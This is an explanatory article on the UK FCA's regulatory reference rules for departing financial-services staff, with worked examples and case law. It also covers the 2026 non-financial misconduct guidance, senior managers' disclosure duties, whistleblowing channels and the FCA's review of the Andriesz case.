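A former employer must disclose serious misconduct no matter how long ago it happened. The FCA gave two reasons for this in 2016: misconduct often takes a long time to come to light, and people have more reason to behave well if future employers will always be told about serious misconduct. Whether old misconduct still counts as serious depends mainly on how important it is for judging the person's fitness for the new job, so the former employer needs to consider that job as well as what the person did. In general, the older the misconduct, the less likely it is to count as serious.

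The FCA lists factors that the former employer should consider:

- **Breaches of the Conduct Rules.** A breach is more serious if it was deliberate, reckless or dishonest, if it happened often or went on for a long time, or if it caused or risked large losses for customers or others. It is less likely to matter still if the cause was inexperience that the person has since overcome.
- **Breaches by the firm.** The person's conduct may have caused the firm to break regulatory requirements. Some breaches by a firm are always likely to be serious, such as failing to meet the basic conditions for being authorised, but the person's own part in them may have been minor.
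- **Dishonesty.** This is important but doesn't settle the matter. The firm may not need to disclose a small, isolated act of dishonesty from many years ago.
- **Dismissal.** The firm considers whether it would have dismissed the person for the conduct if they had still worked there, given its own disciplinary policies and the law on unfair dismissal.
- **Hiring today.** The firm considers whether it would refuse to employ the person now because of what they did, despite the time that has passed.

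Two other rules limit this exception to old misconduct at a firm where the candidate still works, or which they left within the past six years. The hiring firm has to ask only those who employed the candidate in that period, and earlier employers don't have to answer. If a bank dismissed someone for fraud seven years ago, the exception doesn't oblige the bank to tell anybody, because it no longer owes a reference.

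The other weakness is that the FCA's reference rules require firms to keep records of disciplinary action and findings of unfitness only long enough to cover the template's six-year period. A firm that leaves something out because it no longer has the record doesn't break the rules, unless another regulatory requirement obliged it to keep that record. If its records don't cover the whole period, it should tell the hiring firm, but it shouldn't include this warning routinely.

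### How quickly the former employer must reply

The binding rule requires a firm to give the reference "as soon as reasonably practicable". Since 24 April 2026, the FCA's guidance has been that firms should normally do this within four weeks of the request. The period was six weeks under the rules published in 2016.

The FCA shortened the period because firms said that waiting for references delayed recruitment. Some respondents to its consultation wanted a binding deadline, while others valued the flexibility of guidance in complex cases. The FCA kept the four-week period as guidance. The PRA supports this and sees no need to put a deadline in its own rules.

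A firm that takes five weeks to reply may still have complied if the delay came from searching old disciplinary files, but probably hasn't if it came from nobody opening the email. A late reply needn't stop the appointment, since the hiring firm's duty is to take reasonable steps to get the reference, and it can keep pursuing it after the deadline.

A bad reference also doesn't automatically bar the candidate. The hiring firm must consider it when deciding whether the person is fit and proper, but may still conclude that they are. If the firm can't get a reference for someone who needs a regulator's approval, it should explain why in the application.

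### The duty to update a reference

A former employer may learn something important after it has sent the reference. It then has to send the hiring firm an update if three conditions apply:

1. It was itself subject to the SMCR when it gave the reference.
2. It has learned something that would have required it to write the reference differently, or has since reached a finding of unfitness or taken disciplinary action that it would have had to include.
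3. It would be reasonable to consider the difference significant for judging the person's fitness for the job in question.

Before sending anything, the former employer must make reasonable inquiries about where the person now works. It can ask the hiring firm whether the person still works there. For six years after receiving the reference, the hiring firm must answer, even if the former employer doesn't explain why it is asking. The former employer then sends the details in writing as soon as reasonably practicable.

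The former employer doesn't have to send an update if the person has left the hiring firm, the hiring firm is no longer regulated, or the appointment fell through before the person started. It also doesn't have to if it has made reasonable inquiries and still can't find out whether the person works there.

The duty ends six years after the person left the former employer. If they are still working out their notice, the duty applies for as long as they remain employed. After they have left, the former employer doesn't have to report a matter that falls outside the six years ending on the date of the original reference, unless it amounts to serious misconduct.

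The regulators first proposed a much broader duty, under which a firm would have had to update everyone who had received the reference for six years after sending it. Firms objected that each update might restart the six-year period, so in an extreme case they would have to keep records forever. They also worried about sending personal information to companies where the person no longer worked. Some suggested cutting the period to one or two years. In 2016, the FCA kept the six years but counted them from the person's departure, and it restricted updates to the person's current employer. It expected updates to be infrequent.

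The duty to update doesn't oblige a firm to investigate someone who has left, so a firm that doesn't look into old conduct may never have anything to report. The FCA points out that firms can have other reasons to investigate, such as finding out who else was involved or deciding whether to reclaim a bonus.

### Unregulated and overseas employers

The hiring firm has to ask unregulated employers too, so someone moving into a bank from a technology company or a government department needs a reference from that employer. The hiring firm should specify what it wants to know, because the employer may never have seen a regulatory reference. It must ask for information relevant to the person's fitness, but it doesn't have to ask for answers to questions A to F.

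The unregulated employer has no duty to reply under these rules. The FCA accepts that the employer may be unwilling to give enough information, and requires only that the hiring firm take all reasonable steps to get the reference. Some firms had argued that there was no point in asking employers that wouldn't know what was relevant to fitness in a financial job. The FCA replied in 2016 that even a general employment reference could contain important information.

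Some financial groups employ their staff through an unregulated service company. If a member of staff works for a bank in the group and the bank also counts as their employer, the hiring firm should ask both companies for a reference. The bank has to answer even if the employment contract is with the service company, and should get the information it needs from that company.

For employers abroad, the treatment depends on where the firm is based:

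| Former employer | Duty to give a reference |
|---|---|
| UK regulated firm, for someone who worked in its overseas office | Yes |
| Overseas firm regulated in the UK, for someone who worked in its UK branch | Yes, but only about their work for the branch |
| Overseas firm regulated in the UK, for someone who worked only outside the UK branch | No |
| Overseas company not regulated in the UK | No |

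The hiring firm should still take reasonable steps to get information from an overseas employer. If foreign law prevents the employer from giving it, the FCA will take that into account, provided the hiring firm can show this. It could do so with correspondence with the employer or a legal opinion on that country's law.

### A worked example

Suppose an investment adviser worked in a certified role at firm B from 2019 until 30 June 2024. In September 2023, B gave her a formal written warning for breaching the Conduct Rule on due skill, care and diligence. She also worked part-time at a mortgage broker until July 2020. Since leaving B, she has worked for an unregulated software company.

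Firm A wants to hire her for another certified role and asks for references on 1 September 2026. The six-year window therefore starts on 1 September 2020.

| Date | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | She commits a minor lapse at B | B need not disclose it |
| July 2020 | She leaves the mortgage broker | A need not ask the broker, which owes nothing |
| 1 September 2020 | The window opens | |
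| September 2023 | B gives her a written warning | B must disclose it under question F |
| 30 June 2024 | She leaves B | The six years for updating begin |
| 1 September 2026 | A requests references | |
| 29 September 2026 | Four weeks have passed | B should normally have replied by now |
| 30 June 2030 | Six years have passed since she left B | B's duty to update ends |

A has to ask both B and the software company for references. B ticks "Yes" under question A, gives the details of her certified role under question C, and describes the breach and the warning under question F. If B never concluded that she was unfit, it ticks "No" under question E. The software company may answer fully, confirm only her dates of employment or ignore the request.

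If the lapse of March 2020 had begun a single course of conduct that continued until November 2020, the six years would instead run from November, and B would have to disclose the conduct if it was relevant to her fitness. B would also have to consider disclosing the events of March 2020 if they were serious, for example if she had forged a customer's signature.

The broker doesn't have to tell A anything, even if it dismissed her for dishonesty, because she left about six weeks before the period A must ask about.

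Suppose B sends its reference on time and A hires her. In 2028, while dealing with a complaint, B establishes that she falsified customer files in 2022. B must ask A whether she still works there and, if she does, send A the details. If she has moved to a certified job at firm C, B doesn't have to tell A. C should have asked B for a reference when it hired her, and if B gave one, B must update C instead. If she has left financial services, nobody receives an update.

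B's duty to disclose the written warning will end before its duty to update references does. If a firm asks B for a reference in October 2029, B need not mention the warning, because it will be more than six years old by then. From July 2030, B won't have to give any new reference about her or correct an old one, however serious the misconduct it discovers.

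## What happens when someone leaves before an investigation ends, or disputes the reference?

Someone under investigation for misconduct has a reason to resign before the investigation ends, because their employer may then have no disciplinary action or finding of unfitness to report in a reference. The FCA would still get a warning if a senior manager did this, but the next employer depends on what the old one decides to write.

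The old employer also has little reason to keep investigating someone who has left. Firms told the FCA this when it consulted on the reference rules, and warned that references might therefore contain nothing meaningful. A few respondents thought the law already allowed a firm to disclose that someone had resigned under investigation. In its final rules in 2016, the FCA declined to make that disclosure compulsory but accepted that firms might lawfully choose to make it.

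### What the firm should do about an unfinished investigation

The only binding rule on this point lets firms leave out unverified information. The rest is guidance, much of which the FCA rewrote on 24 April 2026.

A firm should, wherever feasible, finish investigating an employee before they leave. But the reference rules don't require firms to investigate current or former employees.

If the firm believes that the employee committed misconduct, but the employee leaves before the investigation is complete, the firm should consider including the details in a reference. It should take into account:

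1. whether the misconduct would be material enough to disclose if it were true;
2. whether the firm has good enough grounds for its belief to reasonably consider it relevant to the person's fitness;
3. whether including it would be fair to the person;
4. whether privacy, employment and other law allows it.

The firm should leave the matter out of the reference unless it has taken sufficient steps to verify it. That doesn't always mean finishing the investigation. The FCA gives the example of a firm that has investigated enough to be satisfied that misconduct took place, but hasn't established details such as the extent of the harm.

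The FCA justified this guidance in its April 2026 policy statement by arguing that hiring firms need to know about relevant suspected misconduct to assess a candidate properly. Respondents generally welcomed the guidance, but some asked for more detail and worried about employment law and the risk of disclosing unproven allegations. The FCA replied that firms already make these judgements case by case.

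### A borderline case

Under the guidance, firms should consider disclosing suspected misconduct, but references "should not be based on unproven allegations or mere suspicions". These two instructions seem to conflict when someone leaves before an investigation ends, because most people would call an allegation unproven if nobody had finished investigating it.

Suppose a fund manager sets the prices of some rarely traded bonds in his fund. A colleague complains that he is overstating them to flatter his results. The compliance team checks six month-end valuations and finds that his prices were well above brokers' quotes in five of them. It invites him to an interview, but he resigns with immediate effect the day before and doesn't attend. Three weeks later, another firm asks for a reference.

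If he overstated the prices deliberately, the overstatement is clearly material, since he was dishonest and investors may have lost money. The firm has also offered him a chance to respond. Its grounds for believing that he did it deliberately are weaker, because it has verified the prices but not the reason for them. He may have been careless or relied on quotes he got by telephone and never recorded.

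The answer would be easier if the firm had found less or more:

| What the firm has when he resigns | Likely treatment in the reference |
|---|---|
| Only the colleague's complaint | Leave it out, because it is a mere suspicion |
| Five high prices and no explanation from him | A matter of judgement; the firm may be able to report the prices, but not that he was dishonest |
| Messages in which he admits inflating the prices, but no estimate of investors' losses | Probably include it, because only the extent of the harm is uncertain |

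The instructions are consistent if "unproven" means the firm lacks good evidence, not that it never reached a formal finding. The FCA's example supports this reading. But the guidance doesn't settle the middle case. One firm might report the five prices and add that he left before it could reach a conclusion. Another might decide against this, worried that it would amount to an accusation. The FCA acknowledges that mentioning unfinished disciplinary proceedings is likely to imply cause for concern. Both firms could probably defend their decision.

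A more serious weakness is that the firm controls how much evidence it has. If the compliance team had dropped the matter as soon as he resigned, before checking any prices, the firm would have had only a complaint and nothing to disclose, and it wouldn't have broken the reference rules. The April 2026 guidance matters mainly when the firm already has evidence, and gives it no reason to look for more.

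In Katten's *Newer market entrants highly vulnerable as FCA regulatory reference rules broaden* (2026), Neil Robson, a partner at the law firm, warns that newly regulated firms, such as crypto companies, may misread the guidance and assume that they never have to mention an incomplete investigation in a reference. He also warns that fear of breaking the rules may lead firms to include rumours and uninvestigated complaints.

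Rumours could also spread from one reference to the next. In 2016, firms asked whether they would have to pass on adverse information from an earlier employer if they couldn't verify it. The FCA replied that it didn't intend to create chains of references.

### The chance to comment

Fairness normally requires a firm to give someone an opportunity to comment on an allegation before including it in a reference. A disciplinary hearing can provide that opportunity, even if nobody was thinking about references at the time. The opportunity covers only the allegation, and the firm doesn't have to show the person the reference.

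If the firm never asked for the person's side of an allegation that would otherwise belong in the reference, it can't simply leave the allegation out. It has to ask for comments, if necessary while preparing the reference. Someone who left two years ago may therefore first hear of a complaint when they are about to start a new job. If they unreasonably refuse to comment, as the fund manager may have done, the firm can include the allegation anyway. The same standards apply when a firm updates a reference.

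The firm must take the person's views into account so far as appropriate, but it doesn't have to include them in the reference. The new employer may therefore never learn that the person disputes the firm's version.

TSB Bank skipped this step in a case from before the present regime. *Truthful Reference was Unfair Dismissal*, in Litigation Letter, reports that in *TSB Bank v Harris* (2000) the bank disclosed complaints about an employee to a prospective employer without ever having told her about them. Industry rules required the disclosure, but the bank had still breached the duty of trust and confidence that the law implies into every employment contract. She resigned, and this counted as an unfair dismissal. The bank could have avoided the breach by telling her about the complaints when the question of a reference arose, or by giving a fuller reference.

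This remedy is available only to people who still work for the firm when it gives the reference, because someone who has already left can't resign over it.

### The duty of care, and how courts have applied it

The main protection for people who have already left comes from *Spring v Guardian Assurance*, a 1994 decision of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. An employment judge summarised the case in a 2019 Employment Tribunals decision, *Mrs G Burrett v Triodos Bank UK Limited*. Employers have no general common law duty to give a reference, but if they give one, they must take reasonable care that it is accurate. An employer that doesn't may be liable in negligence and for breach of contract. The person must prove that they lost a reasonable chance of the job and lost money as a result, but not that they would have got the job.

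In *Bartholomew v London Borough of Hackney* (1999), the Court of Appeal added that a reference must not give an unfair overall impression. An employer can therefore breach its duty even if every sentence in the reference is true.

These duties matter more in finance than elsewhere. An ordinary employer can protect itself by refusing to give a reference or by confirming only dates and job titles, but a firm under the SMCR has to answer the regulatory questions and take care over the answers.

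The High Court considered how much care a referee must take in *Hincks v Sense Network* (2018). Mr Hincks was an independent financial adviser, and Sense Network handled compliance for the firm where he worked. According to Penningtons' *The care expected of a referee* (2018), concerns about his conduct led to a requirement that he get advance approval for all his business. He then failed to get it for some client transactions. He later received a negative reference and sued for negligent misstatement, but the court dismissed the claim, according to Kingsley Napley's *How to write a reference* (2018).

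The court decided that someone writing a reference doesn't normally have to re-examine whether the earlier investigation was fair. But the writer should check obvious errors, and should inquire further after learning something that casts doubt on the underlying material, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases*. In Mr Hincks's case, evidence supported what the reference said, and the court rejected his allegations of bad faith.

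*Hincks* makes it much harder to challenge a reference that relies on a poor investigation. If a firm recorded a wrong conclusion, whoever later writes the reference can generally repeat it without reopening the case. The FCA's April 2026 guidance seems stricter because, under it, a firm that reports misconduct should have reasonable grounds for believing it took place. But the guidance isn't binding, and it's unclear how much weight a court would give it in a claim by a former employee.

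### A dispute over an FCA reference

*Burrett* is one of the few published decisions about a reference on the FCA's template. Triodos Bank dismissed Gorse Burrett, its head of human resources, on 8 August 2018. The bank cited her progress in the role, a growing lack of confidence in her ability to deliver the strategy, and her relationships with the managing director and the group's director of human resources.

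Five days later, the bank sent her the wording it intended to use in any future reference. In it, the bank confirmed her dates of employment and praised her energy, ideas and public speaking. The reference that went to Newbury Building Society on 28 September contained the same text plus the bank's reasons for dismissing her. The reference also said that there were no conduct or regulatory concerns.

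On the regulatory form, the bank answered "No" when asked whether it had found her unfit. But it answered "Yes" to the final question, about other information relevant to her fitness, and referred to the same text. A firm can evidently use that question to tell the next employer that someone got on badly with their bosses, even if it has no complaint about their conduct.

Ms Burrett argued that the bank had maliciously intended to sabotage her career. She lost because the tribunal could hear a contract claim only if it arose from the end of her employment or was outstanding at that point, and the bank had given the reference weeks after her employment ended. The judge added that she would have lost anyway, because her witness statement didn't explain why the reference was inaccurate or misleading. She was also unlikely to lose any money, because she had got the job at the building society,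 which had since removed the reference from her file.

The decision shows how many things a former employee has to get right, including the choice of court. It doesn't establish that what the bank wrote was fair, since she hadn't provided the evidence to decide that, and it doesn't bind other tribunals.

### What a leaver can claim, and how long it takes

Kingsley Napley (2017) warned firms that careless regulatory references could lead to claims for negligent misstatement, defamation and breach of trust and confidence. Defamation is usually the hardest of these claims to win because of qualified privilege, a defence that protects someone who has a duty to pass on information to a person with a proper interest in receiving it. A firm giving a regulatory reference has such a duty. The defence fails if the firm acted maliciously, but malice is difficult to prove.

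| Claim | What the person has to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm carelessly gave an inaccurate or misleading reference, which cost them a reasonable chance of a job | The firm can usually rely on its earlier findings |
| Breach of contract | The firm broke an implied promise to take care over references | An employment tribunal may be unable to hear the claim if the firm gave the reference after they left |
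| Unfair dismissal | The reference destroyed trust and confidence, and they resigned over it | They must still have worked there at the time |
| Defamation | The reference seriously harmed their reputation | Qualified privilege |
| Victimisation | The firm gave a bad reference because they had asserted their rights under equality law | They must prove the connection |

People have won substantial sums for victimisation in cases outside finance. Forbes Solicitors' *Ong v Aberystwyth University* reports an award of £154,526 for future loss of earnings after someone lost a better-paid job with a council because of a "retaliatory and irresponsible" reference. In the Employment Tribunals' *Ms N Righetti v BDW Trading Limited*, the tribunal awarded £16,265 to a woman whose former employer gave her a negative reference after they had settled an earlier claim.

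Any compensation comes long after the candidate has lost the job. Ms Burrett brought her claim in September 2018 and received a judgment in October 2019, after a one-day hearing on the merits. A reference should normally arrive within four weeks, and the hiring firm can reject the candidate the same day it arrives. The FCA's reference rules provide no appeal and no way to suspend a disputed reference during an independent review.

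Data protection law gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but they may not know what a reference says about them, because the Data Protection Act 2018 exempts references given in confidence for employment purposes from the right to see one's own data. Ms Burrett had already been suing over her notice for two months when her reference was disclosed in November 2018, and she raised it only after that.

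Going to court can also damage a person's career, so someone who sues over a reference risks getting a worse one. In *Credibility of witness evidence justified dismissal under FCA's 'fit and proper' test* (2019), the law firm Kingsley Napley discusses *Radia v Jefferies International*, a case in the Employment Appeal Tribunal. It warns that if a judge criticises the credibility of a regulated executive's evidence, the employer may conclude that the executive isn't fit and proper and dismiss them. That conclusion would then appear in references, which would make it very hard to find another job in the industry.

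### Settlements can't buy silence

Many employment disputes end in a settlement, and a leaver might offer to drop a claim in exchange for a clean reference. The FCA bans agreements that limit disclosure, so the firm can't accept if it would have to leave out something relevant. The ban covers settlements through Acas as well as private ones.

The firm and the leaver can still agree on the wording of a reference, as long as it is accurate and includes everything the firm has to disclose. But the firm can't promise to keep that wording, because new facts may come to light. In 2017, Kingsley Napley advised firms to reserve the right to amend their references, so that a leaver couldn't sue them for breach of contract for doing so.

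It is less clear whether the ban covers a deal in which the employee resigns and the firm stops investigating. The firm could argue that it had no duty to investigate and hadn't agreed to hide anything it knew. But the FCA expects firms to finish investigations before the employee leaves where feasible, and the firm would still have to consider disclosing whatever it had already found. A deal made on the first day of an investigation could leave very little to disclose.

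### Bullying and harassment

Disputes over references are likely to become more common now that the Conduct Rules cover more behaviour between colleagues. The FCA's *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services* (2025) introduced guidance on when non-financial misconduct, such as bullying, harassment and violence, breaks the Conduct Rules and how it affects whether someone is fit and proper. The guidance took effect on 1 September 2026, together with a rule that widened the Conduct Rules at firms other than banks. The rule affects around 37,000 firms, according to CMS's *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services*.

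Suppose an insurance broker gave a team leader a formal written warning in October 2026 for bullying a junior colleague. If the bullying broke a Conduct Rule, the broker must disclose the warning whenever it owes a regulatory reference covering that date. Under the narrower rules before September 2026, the broker might have had to disclose the warning only if it considered the bullying relevant to the team leader's fitness.

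The FCA argues that the guidance will help firms make fair and consistent decisions and act decisively when someone falls below the standards. It also expects healthier workplace cultures and more trust in financial services. Firms also wanted guidance. According to HSF Kramer's *UK FCA issues final guidance on non-financial misconduct*, 95% of respondents agreed that they needed it to apply the rules. The original argument for references applies here too, since a bully who resigns quietly can go on to bully colleagues at the next firm.

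The lawyer David Hamilton notes in *Non-financial misconduct* that the guidance covers some behaviour outside work, and that critics think the FCA is stretching its remit. Just before the rules took effect, other lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Non-Financial Misconduct Regime Will Endanger Careers* that firms could unfairly damage people's careers by being too cautious in references and hiring.

Their concern is plausible because of both firms' incentives. A former employer that leaves out a bullying complaint may have to explain itself to the FCA. If it includes the complaint, the employee may sue but will struggle to win. The hiring firm can choose another candidate without deciding whether the complaint is true, and that candidate's past employers may all have kept less careful records.

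Bullying is also harder to verify than financial misconduct. Katten's summary of the legal warnings describes allegations of bullying, harassment and discrimination as often more subjective and more dependent on the facts. Robson adds that many firms treat references as a compliance matter and don't fully involve their lawyers or personnel staff. These firms may also lack a clear way to tell an ordinary personnel problem from a possible breach of the Conduct Rules.

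These are predictions, and some of the people making them stand to gain from disputes. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Clean up or lawyer up*, reports that lawyers expect a lot of work from the new rules. Some legal experts welcomed the change, including those quoted in Professional Adviser's *'Watershed moment' as FCA's non-financial misconduct rules come into force* (2026). Those quoted in Investment Week's *Non-financial misconduct rules mean no more 'turning a blind eye'* (2026) mostly welcomed it too, although they doubted that the rules alone would fix long-standing problems with the industry's culture. After three months, it's too early to know whether references have become more cautious.

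The FCA could already act in the most serious cases. In September 2026, the Upper Tribunal upheld its ban on the financier Crispin Odey but cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.5 million. The case arose from sexual assault allegations by women who had worked for him, and Ward-Brennan notes that the FCA took it up long before the new rules. The rules are likely to matter more in everyday cases that never reach the FCA's enforcement team, such as when a manager shouts at staff and resigns after two of them complain. The former employer then has to decide, usually within four weeks, whether it has enough evidence to tell the next employer.

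## Do the rules record a departing manager's own concerns about the firm?

The departure rules don't require firms to record a departing manager's concerns. Form C and the regulatory reference both contain the firm's account of the manager. A senior manager who thinks the firm is breaking the law would need to use another route to tell the regulator. One of the Conduct Rules requires senior managers to disclose important information while they are in the job. Beyond that duty, they can choose to use whistleblowing channels.

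Suppose a finance director resigns and leaves the board a letter alleging that it misled investors. Under the FCA's departure rules, her accusation doesn't make the firm's Form C qualified, and the firm doesn't have to attach her letter. The firm may have to report the underlying problem under Principle 11, which requires firms to tell the FCA anything about themselves that the regulator would reasonably expect to know. But the board she accused would decide whether to report it.

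### Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4

Rule 4 of the Conduct Rules for senior managers puts a similar duty on the individual, who must disclose "appropriately" any information of which the FCA or PRA "would reasonably expect notice". The rule also applies to stand-ins under the 12-week rule and to non-executive directors who don't need a regulator's approval.

Ordinary staff have a weaker duty to be open and cooperative with the regulators, which mostly concerns how they answer questions. Rule 4 applies even if no regulator has asked anything.

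Under the FCA's longstanding guidance, a senior manager should first consider whether the information falls within their own responsibilities. If it does, they should make sure it reaches the regulator. If it belongs to a colleague's area, they can usually assume the colleague is dealing with it, but should check if unsure. When judging whether someone broke the rule, the FCA considers how significant the information was and whether the person made reasonable inquiries before deciding not to report it.

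Further guidance on Rule 4 took effect on 1 September 2026, the same day as the guidance on non-financial misconduct. The FCA presented its 2026 guidance on the Conduct Rules as clarification. Guidance can't add to the duty in the rule.

The rule is especially demanding for a head of compliance who resigns because the board wants to expand into a risky market. Reporting to the regulators is normally part of her job, so she can't easily assume that somebody else will do it. She should tell the FCA before she leaves if she knows that the firm lacks the controls the law requires for the new business, but she probably has nothing to disclose if she merely thinks the plan is unwise. Many real disputes fall between these two cases, such as when she expects the controls to fail but can't yet point to a breach.

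A departing manager also has mixed incentives to report her concerns. Her report could show that she took reasonable steps to prevent a breach, which would protect her if the FCA later pursued her under the duty of responsibility, but it could also show that she knew about the problem for months and did nothing. If she stays silent, the FCA can't act against her unless it finds out what she knew.

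The Rule 4 duty applies only while someone is in the role. A manager who works out a month after leaving what had been going on has no obligation under the rule to tell anyone, although she can still report it as a whistleblower.

### The channel inside the firm

Chapter SYSC 18 of the FCA's Handbook requires banks, building societies, larger credit unions, insurers and PRA-supervised investment firms to run an internal whistleblowing channel. These firms had to appoint a "whistleblowers' champion" by March 2016 and comply with the rest of the rules by September 2016. Most other firms can treat the rules as good practice, although many investment firms need some procedure for staff to report breaches.

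A firm under the full rules must accept concerns from anyone, including former employees. The concerns don't have to be about lawbreaking, since breaches of the firm's own policies and behaviour likely to damage its reputation also count. The firm must:

- let people report in several ways, and protect their confidentiality if they ask for it;
- assess each concern and escalate it where appropriate, including to the regulators;
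- take reasonable measures to stop anyone under its control from victimising the whistleblower;
- tell its UK staff that they can go straight to the FCA or PRA.

The champion oversees the independence and effectiveness of these arrangements but doesn't have to handle individual cases. The FCA expects the champion to be a non-executive director if the firm has one, because a non-executive doesn't run the business that people are complaining about. At least once a year, the firm must prepare a report on whistleblowing for its board.

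The firm's internal whistleblowing channel is more useful to a junior trader who wants to bypass a manager than to a senior manager who has already argued with the board and lost. The whistleblowers' champion sits on that board and may have voted for the plan the senior manager objects to. The firm might escalate her concern to the FCA, but she can only be sure the FCA receives it if she reports it herself.

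### What a settlement agreement has to say

A senior manager who leaves after a dispute will often sign a settlement agreement with a confidentiality clause. Under SYSC 18, a firm covered by the full rules must include a term stating that nothing in the agreement prevents the person from making a "protected disclosure", meaning whistleblowing protected by the Employment Rights Act 1996. The FCA's suggested wording also covers disclosures about matters the person has already reported to someone else.

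The firm also mustn't ask the person to warrant that they have made no such disclosure, or that they know of nothing they could disclose. Without this ban, a firm could make a payment conditional on such a warranty. Anyone who signed and later went to the FCA would have contradicted it and might have to return the money.

A solo-regulated investment firm doesn't have to include the term, but it still can't use a contract to stop a leaver from making a protected disclosure. The 1996 Act makes any agreement void to the extent that it purports to stop a worker from doing so. The compulsory term is still useful because a leaver who reads a long confidentiality clause may not know they have this protection.

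The law protects a disclosure only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime or a breach of a legal obligation. For a report to the FCA, the worker must also reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true and within the FCA's remit. An objection to the pace of expansion doesn't qualify unless the worker suspects a related breach. A departing chair or non-executive director may not be protected, since it's doubtful whether people who hold an office without an employment contract count as workers.

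### Retaliation after the job has ended

After someone leaves, their old firm can still harm them through a reference. For several years it was unclear whether the law protected whistleblowers against this, because the Court of Appeal had held in *Fadipe v Reed Nursing Personnel* (2001) that a similar protection, for employees who raise safety concerns, covered only harm done during employment.

The same court departed from *Fadipe* in *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006). Ms Woodward left the bank in 1994 and years later claimed that it had damaged her prospects, including by failing to provide a reference, because she had blown the whistle while working there. The lower tribunals considered themselves bound by *Fadipe* and rejected the claim. The Court of Appeal held that the law protects whistleblowers from retaliation after their employment ends as well as before. The House of Lords had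 already read discrimination law this way in 2003, and the Court of Appeal judges saw no sense in ending the protection when an employee left.

The court decided only whether such a claim was possible, not whether Abbey National had retaliated. Its ruling means that employment tribunals can hear a leaver's claim even when the harm occurs after the job has ended. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the disclosure itself can also come after the person has left.

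Once a whistleblower who disputes a reference has shown that she made a protected disclosure and suffered harm, the employer has to show why it acted as it did. It loses if the disclosure materially influenced its decision. Other people who dispute a reference don't have this advantage.

A regulatory reference makes that harder to judge, because the firm can reply that the FCA's rules required it to disclose whatever was relevant to her fitness. Suppose it reports a genuine old complaint about her management style. She could still win if the firm would have left the same complaint out of anyone else's reference. To prove this, she would need to know what the reference said and how the firm had treated comparable people, and she may not learn either without suing.

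If she wins, and the firm is covered by the full whistleblowing rules, it must promptly report the case to the FCA. The FCA treats evidence that a firm harmed a whistleblower as serious, and may use it to question whether the firm or the staff involved are fit and proper. This reporting duty does not apply if the firm settles before judgment.

### The fine on Barclays' chief executive

The regulators' best-known action over the treatment of a whistleblower concerned Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. In June 2016, the bank received an anonymous letter that criticised its recruitment of a senior employee and questioned how Staley had dealt with concerns about that person at a previous employer.

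Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it. Colleagues told him this was inappropriate, and the work stopped. He resumed the search the next month, mistakenly believing he now had clearance. The security team got help from a US law enforcement agency but never identified the author.

In May 2018, the FCA and PRA together fined him £642,430, after a 30% discount for settling. They found that he had broken the Conduct Rule on due skill, care and diligence. The letter was partly about him, so he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the bank's response. He should also have got explicit confirmation before restarting the search. The regulators didn't find that he had acted without integrity or was unfit for his job, and he remained chief executive until 2021.

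Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, and the regulators made the bank report to them annually on its whistleblowing arrangements. The penalty showed that a chief executive could be personally liable even though the search failed and nobody suffered reprisals. It may have done less to reassure potential whistleblowers, since he kept running the bank after trying to identify one.

### What happens to reports that reach the FCA

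Anyone can report concerns about a firm directly to the FCA. The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) lists 1,375 whistleblowing reports in the year to 31 March 2026, 22% more than the year before, containing 4,375 separate allegations. The FCA's *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022* gives totals of 1,153 reports for 2019-20 and 1,046 for 2020-21.

The FCA attributes the latest increase to continued trust in its process, but more wrongdoing or greater awareness of the channel could also explain it. A better sign of trust is that 68% of whistleblowers gave their contact details, the same share as the year before. The FCA may be unable to ask for more information about the remaining reports, which number roughly 440.

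The FCA closed 1,252 cases during the year, some of which it may have received earlier:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant action, such as enforcement, an independent expert's review of the firm, or restrictions on a firm or individual | 59 | 5% |
| Other direct action, such as visiting the firm or requesting information | 464 | 37% |
| The report informed the FCA's work, with no direct action on it | 662 | 53% |
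| Recorded for future reference, with no sign of harm | 43 | 3% |
| Other, including duplicates and matters outside the FCA's remit | 24 | 2% |

Direct action therefore followed in 42% of cases, compared with about a third of those that the FCA had received and closed between January 2022 and its survey that year. But most of this action was inquiries, and the table doesn't show how many of the allegations were true. The largest category, reports that "informed our work", is also the hardest to assess, because such a report may have provided the missing evidence in a large investigation, or a supervisor may have read it once and filed it.

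The figures don't separate senior managers from other staff, or former workers from current ones. Former workers do use the channel. One told the FCA in 2023 about governance, controls, conflicts of interest and alleged misconduct by people in senior roles at a former employer, and later complained about how the FCA handled the information. The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who independently reviews complaints against the financial regulators, did not uphold the complaint.

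### The review of the FCA's own conduct

The FCA's handling of another leaver is now under review. Simon Andriesz, a former managing director at the brokerage BGC Group, took his own life in September 2026. According to The London Economic's *MPs call for investigation following death of Lutnick-Epstein whistleblower* (2026), he had left the firm in 2017 and had made allegations to the FCA, including misuse of brokers' bonuses. BGC denies this, and the FCA had told him that the evidence was insufficient.

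Andriesz had accused the UK and US authorities of failing to protect him from possible retaliation. Norman (2026) reports in *We have to take difficult decisions with whistleblowers, says FCA boss* that the FCA had apologised to him for giving misleading information about how he would qualify for whistleblower protection. People who are wrong about whether the law protects them may take a risk they would otherwise have avoided, or keep quiet when they would have been protected. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October that the FCA needed to reflect on how it had communicated and engaged with Andriesz.

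On 2 November 2026, the FCA published the review's terms of reference. According to EconoTimes' *FCA Expands Andriesz Whistleblower Review, Sets Spring 2027 Report* (2026), the review will examine whether the FCA met its legal duties and followed its internal procedures, including when he raised concerns that he had suffered for speaking out. It covers a period from 2017 or earlier through 2026. The FCA expects to give a progress update in January 2027 and publish the final report in spring 2027.

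Lea Paterson, an independent non-executive director of the FCA, is leading the review. She doesn't run the FCA's whistleblowing team, but she sits on the board of the organisation she is examining, so the review is less detached than a group of MPs had asked for. Law360's *MPs Call For Whistleblower-Handling Probe As AGM Hijacked* reports that they called for an independent investigation into how the FCA handles whistleblowers. The review's terms also centre on one man's case, so it may not establish how the FCA treats whistleblowers in general.

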